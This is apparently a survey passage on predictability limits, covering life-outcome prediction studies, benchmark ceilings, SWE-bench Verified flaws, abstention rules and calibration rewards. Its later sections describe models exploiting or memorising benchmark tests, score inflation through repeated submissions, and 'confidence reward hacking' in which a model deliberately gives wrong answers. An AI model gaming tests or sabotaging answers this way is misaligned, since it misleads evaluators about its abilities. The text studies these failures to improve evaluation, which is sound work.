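Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any longer one could. Finzi and colleagues prove that, when computing time is limited, the same holds for the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string. If the seed has 100 bits and the output has a million, the ordinary entropy is 100 bits, but the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero. The result again assumes that such generators exist.

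One experiment tested language models on cellular automata. In these systems, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets its next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from the starting row, which determines the answer completely. They learned rule 15 quickly and improved steadily on rule 54, but made no progress on rule 30, although a short program could compute the answer with about 3,000 cell updates. When rule 30 ran for only eight steps, a transformer learned to predict the result perfectly. Predicting the starting row from the result was still harder than it should have been, given the information available.

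Another experiment combined missing information with difficult computation. It again used rule 30 with 32 cells and four steps, but hid the first h cells from the model. The model's loss eventually settled at h bits, the amount of information withheld. The computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, so someone who stopped training early would have overestimated how much information was missing.

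The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 1.0 to 0.6 bits per example over a million examples, the model has absorbed roughly 200,000 bits of structure. A more rigorous method, which trains a second model on data generated by the first, takes two to ten times as long. The simple estimate is typically several times larger than the rigorous one, but both methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

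Epiplexity measures how much a model has to learn, which neither mutual information nor V-information does. Finzi and colleagues propose it mainly for choosing training data. Epiplexity does not show whether the inputs determine the target, since coin flips and 48 steps of rule 30 both produce a flat loss curve, with high entropy and little epiplexity.

The formal definition also only partly answers their own objection, because it limits the running time of the program but not the time needed to find it. For noisy parity with a fixed subset of 100 bits, a program can list the subset, which takes about 100 bits. Given thousands of examples, this program has the lowest total, so the labels count as predictable under the definition, apart from the noise, even if nobody could find the subset. Estimates from real training runs avoid this problem but depend on how the model was trained.

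More computation can also make apparent randomness disappear abruptly. On rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that worked through the intermediate rows. The step-by-step model did worse with little computation but suddenly did better above a certain threshold, probably because it had learned the simple rule itself.

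## Verdicts of unpredictability tested in practice

A target may be predictable even if past predictions of it were poor, and an estimated limit on accuracy can be too low. Both have happened in practice, and researchers have sometimes gathered enough evidence to check the original verdict.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The interviews with Charles, Hennessey and other families, described in the opening section, followed a large prediction contest. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports its results. The contest used a survey of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, but had not yet released the age 15 data, so no contestant could have seen the answers.

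Contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, along with the age-15 outcomes for half of the families, and had to predict the outcomes for the other half. The organisers let contestants check their scores on some of the families in that other half and kept the rest for the final evaluation. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

The six outcomes were the child's grade average and "grit" (a measure of perseverance), the household's eviction and material hardship, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) gives the best R-squared as 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four. An R-squared of 0.19 means that the typical (root-mean-square) error is only 10% smaller than it would be if the average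 were predicted for everyone.

The winners also did only slightly better than a model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or a close proxy, measured at age 9. Many submissions did worse than this model.

The teams used a wide range of methods, but their predictions were more similar to one another than the best of them was to the truth. The teams mostly predicted the same families badly. Salganik and colleagues conclude that the low accuracy cannot easily be blamed on any particular researcher or method. That seems right, but all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families, so a shortage of training cases would have limited them all in similar ways.

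A low R-squared can also understate how useful a prediction is when the outcome is rare. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 6% of the training families had experienced eviction, compared with 21% for job loss and 23% for job training, which makes the R-squared values hard to compare. Suppose a model identified a tenth of families with a 22% risk of eviction, and the rest had a 4.2% risk. Its R-squared would be only 0.05, but a housing charity might find the fivefold difference in risk very useful.

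### What the interviews found

Lundberg and colleagues chose their 40 families partly because the winning model had been badly wrong about many of the children. They also included some well-predicted children for comparison. They did not tell the main interviewer what grades each child had received or what the model had predicted.

The model predicted a grade average of 3.06 for one child, Bella, but her actual average was 1.50. Her father had died after the last survey available to the model, and her mother had become depressed. For another child, Lola, the model predicted 3.04, and she reported 3.75. Her mother had been involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school, her grandparents gave her an address in a better school district, and an aunt later employed her mother. The survey could have included questions about these helpers but did not.

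The interviews did not reveal a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The important circumstances differed from family to family. One boy had a wealthy family from another state as mentors, and another had a landlord who built him a gym in the basement. A survey could add thousands of questions about such things, but each would matter to few children.

Lundberg and colleagues therefore expected that people's life outcomes would usually be hard to predict from survey data. They expected exceptions where the forecast covers a very short period, or where an earlier measurement of the same outcome predicts the later one well.

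### Hundreds of outcomes from the same survey

The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...* (October 2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same survey's earlier data. They prepared more than 15,000 inputs and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, including penalised regressions, decision trees and small neural networks. To avoid rewarding models that did well by chance, they chose the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another.

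The median R-squared was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the training average for everyone. On the five outcomes also used in the contest, the results were close to those of the winning teams.

Some outcomes were much more predictable than the rest:

| Outcome at age 15 | R² of chosen model | R² with a single input |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
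| Child's measured height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Caregiver ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Doctor diagnosed child with asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Most of these are stable traits or circumstances that the survey had already measured, which fits the exception Lundberg and colleagues had predicted. The last column shows a regression on whichever single input had the strongest linear relationship with the outcome. The median advantage of the elaborate procedure over this regression was 0.01 across all 484 outcomes and only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth.

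Cantrell and colleagues found that a regression with two inputs, the child's sex and height percentile at age 9, predicted height as well as the chosen complex model did. Both had an R-squared of 0.62. The complex model had looked like a success because its R-squared was nearly twice that of a regression on sex alone.

Outcomes about parents were easier to predict than outcomes about children (medians of 0.11 and 0.02), even among outcomes the survey had not measured before. Scales that combine several questions had a higher median than other outcomes (0.06 against 0.02), probably because averaging removes some of the noise in individual answers. These differences were modest, and every category contained outcomes much easier or harder to predict than its median.

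### What the low scores leave open

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the contest does not show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. That claim would require evidence that the best models were close to the best possible predictor from these inputs. The variety of methods supports this, but the small number of families relative to inputs counts against it. The claim would also require evidence that missing inputs or a badly measured outcome did not cause the low scores, and the interviews suggest that some inputs were missing.

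The first problem could be large. In the linear simulation from the section on pilot samples, 10,000 inputs could together explain 67% of the variance, but the best predictor trained on 1,000 examples explained only 4%. An R-squared of 0.03 from about 2,000 families and 15,000 inputs is therefore compatible with a much higher limit. Scores below zero certainly result from learning error, because the best possible predictor never does worse than predicting the average.

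However, the simulation spread the signal thinly over all the inputs. If a few survey questions carried most of the information about an outcome, 2,000 families should have been enough to reveal them. The small advantage over a single input suggests that any remaining signal is spread over many weak inputs or hidden in complicated combinations. The method that estimates explainable variance without training a predictor might help to settle whether such signal exists, but the sample size is borderline. For 15,000 inputs and an error of about 0.04, the method needs on the order of 2,200 examples, ignoring constant factors.

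Asking better questions might help more than adding families. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study of births and adoptions in which a small survey gave better predictions than a large population register, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. Cantrell and colleagues did not test newer methods such as TabPFN, a model pretrained on many tables of data, which might do better with small samples.

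Predictability also varies with age and outcome. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of people in their 40s in which predictions of hourly wages had an R-squared of 0.53, while total income and employment status were hard to predict. In the contest, entrants predicted outcomes six years ahead for adolescents from poorer-than-average families. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the contest supports the narrower conclusion that predictions of individual lives from the data usually available are likely to be poor, particularly for young and marginalised people. The 484 outcomes strengthen that conclusion for this survey but do not extend it to other data.

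### Sex from retinal photographs

Experts can also be wrong about what information an input contains. Ophthalmologists could not tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and knew of no visible difference between the sexes. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained neural networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. The networks identified sex with an AUC of 0.97, which means that, given a random man and a random woman, they would rate the man as more likely to be male 97% of the time.

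The same photographs were much less informative about some other targets. The AUC was 0.71 for whether a patient smoked and 0.70 for whether the patient would have a major cardiac event such as a heart attack.

An unexpectedly good result can come from a shortcut, a clue that happens to accompany the label in one dataset. If one clinic treated mostly women and used a different camera, a network could learn to predict sex by recognising the camera. Poplin and colleagues mapped the image areas that influenced the predictions, and the maps highlighted anatomical features such as the optic disc and blood vessels. Such maps are weak evidence against a shortcut, since they show where a network found its information but not what that information was.

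Later studies provided better evidence. In 2021, Edward Korot and colleagues trained another model on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Its accuracy was 86.5% on other photographs from that study and 78.6% on 252 photographs from a specialist eye hospital. Among the hospital's photographs, it was correct for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit at the centre of vision. There is no obvious reason why a model that relied only on the camera would do worse on diseased foveas. Still, the lower accuracy at the hospital shows that a score from one dataset may not hold in another.

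In 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues used a trained network to find visible differences between men's and women's retinas. From maps of the network's decisions, they listed 14 possible differences. Nine of these held up in a second dataset, and five of the nine held up in a third. Men's retinas had longer and more branched blood vessels, for example, and were darker around the optic disc. The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance at telling sex from the photographs before the training and did significantly better afterwards. The photographs therefore contained information about sex, and ophthalmologists could learn to see at least part of it.

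### Recorded race from X-rays

Radiologists know of no reliable sign of a patient's race in an X-ray, but Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that ordinary neural networks predicted the race recorded in patients' files with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. The results held on data from other hospitals. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

Gichoya and colleagues checked several possible shortcuts by trying to predict race from them directly. Body mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, and the patients' diagnoses and breast density each gave 0.61. They also filtered the images to remove either coarse shapes or fine detail. The networks could still predict race from some filtered images that radiologists could not recognize as X-rays.

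These checks make the listed shortcuts an unlikely explanation for the full result, but they cannot rule out a shortcut that nobody thought to test. In 2024, William Lotter found that technical details of how hospitals take and process chest X-rays influence predictions of race, partly because these details differ between racial groups in the datasets. His finding does not show that these details explain all of the accuracy.

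Whether a shortcut matters depends on the question. A clue from the X-ray machine is as good as one from the body for showing that the image file contains information about the recorded label, but it does not show that the patient's anatomy reveals the label. The clue may also disappear when a hospital replaces its equipment.

In both cases, experts consulted for a feasibility study would have said that the inputs contained nothing useful. Both cases also had far more training data than the survey of families. An expert's failure to see a pattern is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than the failure of many models trained on plenty of data.

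### Why a score can exceed a ceiling

No predictor can beat the Bayes error on average over new cases, so a score above the supposed ceiling needs another explanation, such as chance. In the four-group example, the highest possible accuracy is 80%, but a predictor with that accuracy has about a 19% chance of scoring 84% or more on a test of only 100 people. If ten such predictors were tested on separate samples of 100 people, the chance that at least one would score that high is about 88%. With 10,000 people per test, this would almost never happen. *ProbabilityBench* removes this source of error by scoring each answer against the exact class probability instead of a single sampled label, which is possible because its data are simulated.

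Repeated testing can inflate a score even if the answers stay secret. Suppose a benchmark has 500 yes-or-no questions whose recorded answers are coin flips. Someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses and learns only the score of each. They flip every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then take the majority answer to each question. This combined submission would score about 87% on the benchmark, but only 50% on a new set of coin flips.

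A model may also have seen the answers, either in its training data or during the test, as when *ProbabilityBench*'s agents looked them up. The usual defence is to keep the test set private. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that contamination is at least five different problems and that a private test set addresses only one of them. The exact categories are uncertain, however, because two outside reviewers who applied them to published documents agreed only weakly (median kappa 0.21).

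The ceiling may be wrong. It may come from labels made differently from the ones used for scoring, as with CIFAR-10H, or from an estimator that tends to overestimate the minimum error. The model may also have an input that was left out when the ceiling was calculated. If the four-group data included a record number that happened to determine the target in group C, the true ceiling would be 92.5%, and a score of 90% would not be suspicious.

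Inflated scores also affect estimates of ceilings. FeeBee, the test that adds label noise to real datasets, assumes that the true Bayes error is no higher than the error of the best published model. *ProbabilityBench* points out that this assumption fails if the model has overfitted the test set, and that it is becoming harder to maintain for language models and agents.

### Benchmarks with a built-in ceiling

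On most benchmarks the ceiling is unknown or close to 100%, so a leak cannot push a score visibly above it. In *CapBencher*, Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane (2026) propose that benchmark makers lower the ceiling on purpose by rewriting each question to have several valid answers and recording one at random as correct.

A question could ask a model to add either 1 or 2 to 6 times 7. Both 43 and 44 are valid, and a coin flip decides which one is marked correct. A model that can do the arithmetic but has no information about the coin flips will score 50% on average. On 500 such questions, it would have about a 0.4% chance of scoring 56% or more. A much higher score would be strong evidence that the model had learned the recorded answers, or that someone had tuned it through repeated submissions.

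A score below the ceiling does not rule out a leak. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions and has memorised the recorded answers to a random fifth of the benchmark. It would score about 44%, which is below the ceiling but above the 30% it would have scored without the leak. The method also cannot detect a leak of the questions and their solutions if the recorded choices remain secret. Finally, it halves the score differences between models without leaked answers, so it takes more questions to tell them apart. For example, models that can solve 80% and 90% of the questions have expected scores of 40% and 45%.

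*ProbabilityBench* describes two related designs for programming tasks. CapCode randomises the tests that check a program, and ImpossibleBench makes the tests contradict the instructions. A model that follows the instructions in ImpossibleBench should fail every task, so any pass is a sign that a model has exploited the tests.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, accidentally contains some nearly impossible tasks. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the report or request and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code. The change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, most of which the project's developers wrote alongside the original fix.

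The benchmark's makers knew that some reports might not contain enough information. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that 93 software developers checked 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task, and that 500 were kept. Epoch AI had estimated the remaining error rate at 5–10%, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a larger problem. The company selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

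In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the report did not mention. One report was a request for a diagram tool to recognise Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that appeared in the original fix but not in the report, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not requested in the report. One original fix had resolved three problems with a mathematical function, but the task described only one, and models that correctly fixed that one failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

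In these tasks, the inputs did not determine the target. Many programs would satisfy the report, but only some would pass the tests, and a model could not determine which from the report or the code. It could still sometimes guess a natural name such as get_annotation, so "nearly impossible" is more accurate than "impossible".

The 138 tasks were not a random sample, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If those 82 were impossible without inside information, and all the other tasks were sound, a model without that information could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the total score alone would not have revealed a problem. The evidence came from individual tasks, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

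One of these required a new option called edit_only in Django, a framework for building websites, but the report did not clearly ask for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1, and included a plan to implement it. The model could have learned about the option from Django's public release notes, without having seen the benchmark. Its training thus supplied an extra input that the benchmark's makers had not counted on.

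OpenAI also looked for direct signs of memorised solutions. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out memorised details. All three reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact condition added in one fix, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix when given little more than its identification number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. The examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they do not show how much this raised the models' scores.

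OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Human reviewers put the figure at 34.1%, and an automated review with a final human check put it at 27.4%.

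Some of the broken tasks had the opposite fault, with tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault reviewers chose most often. About 25% had other faults, most of which would make correct solutions fail. If no model could pass any of that 25%, the highest possible score would be about 75%, but the best models had reached 80.3%. Either the reviewers were too strict, or models were passing some of these tasks by guessing what the tests required or by recalling the original fixes.

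## What a model should do with an ambiguous input

A programmer asked to make a diagram tool recognise type hints could ask what to call the new function. A model taking SWE-bench gains nothing by asking, because replying with a question fails the tests just as a broken program does. In ordinary use, a model can respond in several ways when the input does not determine the answer.

Giving one answer works well when the input nearly determines it, as in groups A and D. Stating probabilities tells the user more, but it can sound absurd. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) imagine a chatbot saying it is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday. A vaguer answer that is probably true, such as "sometime in autumn", would be more useful.

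A model can also return a set of labels. If the set must contain the right label with at least 90% probability, the smallest possible set is "positive" for group A, "negative" for group D, and both labels for groups B and C. The set therefore does not distinguish an 80% chance from a 50% chance.

When a question has several meanings, the model can answer each of them. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. A reply covering both would have avoided the mistake. Answering every meaning soon becomes unwieldy, since three independent two-way ambiguities produce eight readings.

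The model's remaining options are to abstain (decline to answer) or to ask a question. Whether either is worthwhile depends on how its drawbacks compare with the harm of a wrong answer.

### When to abstain

C. K. Chow published the optimal rule in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. The best answer to input x is wrong with probability 1 − max_y p(y | x), so this is also its expected cost. Abstaining is cheaper whenever

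max_y p(y | x) < 1 − c.

In the four-group example, the average loss from answering is 0.05 in groups A and D, 0.20 in B and 0.50 in C. If the loss from abstaining is 0.3, the model should abstain only in group C. This reduces the overall average loss from 0.20 to 0.15, and the model is wrong for 10% of the three quarters of people it answers. If the loss from abstaining were only 0.1, the model should also abstain in group B. With two classes and an abstention loss above 0.5, it should never abstain.

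The cost of abstaining can vary from case to case, for example because a specialist is harder to reach at night. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the same rule with c replaced by a cost c(x) that depends on the input.

To apply Chow's rule, a model only has to know which side of the threshold a probability is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If abstaining costs 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. This answers the objection in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) that the rule is optimal only if the exact class probabilities are known, which never happens in practice.

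Errors in confidence matter when they cross the threshold. With an abstention penalty of 0.3, an overconfident model with 0.90 confidence on group C answers there, and the average penalty returns to 0.20. An underconfident model with 0.65 confidence on group B abstains on both B and C, for an average penalty of 0.175.

### When to ask a question

A question is worth asking if the answer is expected to save more than the question costs. Write r for the error probability of the best guess. Before asking, the model's lowest expected cost is the smaller of r and c, because it can either guess or abstain. The user's reply changes r to some new value r′, so the model should ask when

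min(r, c) − E[min(r′, c)] > price of asking.

Suppose one question fully resolves group C, reducing the loss there from 0.30, the penalty for abstaining, to zero. If asking adds a penalty of 0.10, asking everyone in group C lowers the average loss over all four groups from 0.15 to 0.10. With the same penalty, no question is worth asking in groups A and D, because it could reduce the loss there by at most 0.05.

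Users can also give wrong replies. If the reply in group C points to the right label only 80% of the time, the remaining error is 0.20, and asking reduces the loss by 0.10, which only just offsets the penalty for asking. At 70%, asking doesn't reduce the loss at all, because the model could do equally well by abstaining.

Even a question that never changes the best guess can be worth asking. For example, the question from the opening section splits group B into halves with η = 0.6 and η = 1.0. Once it has the answer, a model that can abstain for a loss of 0.3 would abstain in the first half and answer with certainty in the second. The average loss in group B falls from 0.20 to 0.15, so the question is worth up to 0.05.

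Medical tests can help resolve an ambiguous input. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, which could mean appendicitis or a kidney stone. A clinician might order a blood count and a urine test before choosing between them. These tests cost money and delay the diagnosis.

This calculation evaluates questions one at a time, which can be a mistake. If the label is the parity of several bits and two are missing, learning only one of them doesn't help predict the label, but learning both determines it. A model that evaluated each question separately would therefore ask neither.

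### Three messages that call for different next steps

Chow's rule depends only on the largest class probability, so it treats all causes of uncertainty alike. But a person who receives no answer needs to know the cause to decide what to do next.

| Message | What it implies | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| "I do not know" | The model lacks knowledge that others may have | Search, consult an expert or try another model |
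| "This cannot be known from what you gave me" | No predictor could settle the answer from this input | Supply the missing information |
| "People disagree about this" | People give different answers to the same input | Decide whose judgement or which rule applies |

A model could assign a probability of 0.5 in all three cases. If its training data contained nobody from group D, it should answer "I do not know" for a person from that group, because labelled cases from D would help. For group C, a larger model or more training examples would not help, and the user needs to provide another input. If group C's labels split because annotators hold fixed opposing views, more facts about the person may not help either, and the user then has to choose between those views.

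"This cannot be known" is the hardest of the three to justify. Before 2018, an ophthalmologist might have wrongly said it about a patient's sex in a retinal photograph. It is also wrong for a message encrypted with RSA, which contains all the information needed to recover the text. "I do not know" would be true in both cases, so it is the safer output unless the model can identify what is missing. If it can, it should name the missing detail, because a bare "I do not know" leaves the user unaware that one more detail would be enough.

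When asked "What does PGGB stand for?" in November 2025, three chatbots each made up a different answer, one of them "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* to show that models guess where a reliable assistant would admit ignorance or ask for context. The abbreviation may be unfamiliar to the model and also have several meanings, so the best reply would be to say so and ask where the user saw it.

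### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that models keep guessing partly because of how developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could score it below an answer with factual errors.

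In the four-group example, a model that guesses in group C has an expected accuracy of 80%, while one that abstains there scores 67.5%. Developers who choose models by accuracy would pick the one that guesses, even if a wrong answer is more than three times as bad for users as no answer.

The same thing happened with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy despite making nearly four times as many errors. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from declining to answer.

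Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 when t = 0.5 and 9 when t = 0.9. Giving t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. Under this second scheme, with t = 0.7 to match the abstention cost of 0.3, the model that abstains in group C scores 0.85 and the one that always guesses scores 0.80.

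To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues applied a filter to four models in February 2026. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, and the filter kept the first answer if the two agreed and abstained otherwise.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with filter | Score with stated penalty of 1 | Same, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
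| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The filter lowers accuracy but raises the score once errors are penalised. It raised the penalised score even when the models were not told about the penalty, so the difference comes from the penalty itself rather than from telling the models about it. Telling them also helped. Without the filter, mentioning the penalty in the prompt raised GPT-5's penalised score from 0.05 to 0.18.

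None of this proves that grading causes models to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them experimentally. Stating a threshold also does not ensure that a model will follow it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed how often small open models abstained.

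Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so the model must apply its own. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. Under Chow's rule, that threshold would be right for a user who thinks giving no answer is about 61% as bad as giving a wrong one.

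### Training models to state honest confidence

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, usually gives a language model 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This favours guessing just as accuracy grading does. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for a confidence q along with its answer and use the reward

correct − (q − correct)²,

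where "correct" is 1 or 0. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. If the answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Other combinations can reward deliberate mistakes. Under the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The table shows the expected reward for a model that gives its best answer, which has a 30% chance of being right, and states 30% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 in every row.

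| Reward | Expected reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 |
| Brier score only | −0.21 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.09 |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | −0.12 |
| Correctness and log loss (in nats) | −0.31 |

When an honest attempt would earn less than zero, a model can earn more by sabotaging its answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and show that it can arise on practical datasets. They also work out which rewards prevent it. The reward must be proper, and an honest model's average reward must never fall as its chance of being right rises.

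Damani and colleagues' reward is closely related to the stated thresholds. Suppose that at threshold t a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and abstaining earns nothing. A model that states a confidence of q counts as answering at every threshold below q and abstaining at every higher one. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it earns q − q²/2 when correct and −q²/2 when wrong, exactly half of Damani and colleagues' reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this connection. A user who considers abstaining 0.3 times as bad as a wrong answer can therefore ignore any answer that a well-trained model gives with confidence below 0.7.

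Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining two paragraphs, with one, both or neither of those paragraphs removed. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a model trained only to be correct. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03 on these questions and from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics problems. On six datasets unlike the paragraph questions, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training, so the improvement carried over only partly. The reward treats all causes of uncertainty alike, so the stated confidence does not show which of the three messages applies.

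Several other methods use the same principle. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) applies a logarithmic score to the model's confidence in an answer it has already given. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes the stated confidence directly with a version of the Brier score, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning is unnecessary when the correct label is known, because training directly on a proper score reaches the same optimum with less noise.

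Puri and colleagues extended Damani and colleagues' reward to lists of answers. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be plausible, their model listed three diagnoses and gave its confidence in each. Its lists contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 from three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer. But its first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The reward does not depend on the order of the list, which may partly explain the lower accuracy. A clinician choosing tests might prefer the list, but the single-answer model would be better for someone who will act on one diagnosis.

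For targets that depend on human judgement, a model can learn from the whole distribution of annotators' labels. If 60% of annotators call a message polite, training on the majority label pushes the model's prediction towards 100%, while training on the soft label, which keeps the annotators' proportions, pushes it towards 60%. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods by training small classifiers on fixed embeddings. Divergence here means the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the annotators' distribution and the model's, so lower is better.

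| Dataset | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, soft label | Divergence, majority label | Divergence, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs) | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H subset (photographs) | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels brought the models closer to the annotators on all three datasets without a significant loss of accuracy. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but the figures in their table average about 20%, and only the photograph dataset reaches 32%. The models' uncertainty still matched the annotators' disagreement only loosely. On ChaosNLI, the correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.28.

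### Whose judgement to give on subjective questions

Suppose ten people judge whether a comment is toxic and split six to four. A model could follow the majority, report the split, or give the answer the person asking would accept.

The argument for predicting the majority label is that a moderator has to keep or remove the comment, and a mistake on a close call does little harm. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, argue that either label is defensible after a 6–4 split, and they weight errors by how one-sided the vote was. Under their formula, a mistake on a unanimous 10–0 comment counts about seven times as much as one on a 6–4 comment. A simple classifier of online comments had an error rate of 5.3% but a weighted error of 1.8%, because most of its mistakes were on disputed comments.

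But a close vote can still matter, because the four people in the minority may be the ones the comment insults. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that people from different demographic groups judge politeness differently, so a majority vote could repeatedly overrule the same people. One way to avoid deciding close cases automatically, which Kang and Mussmann mention, is to predict which medical cases will divide experts and send those for a second opinion.

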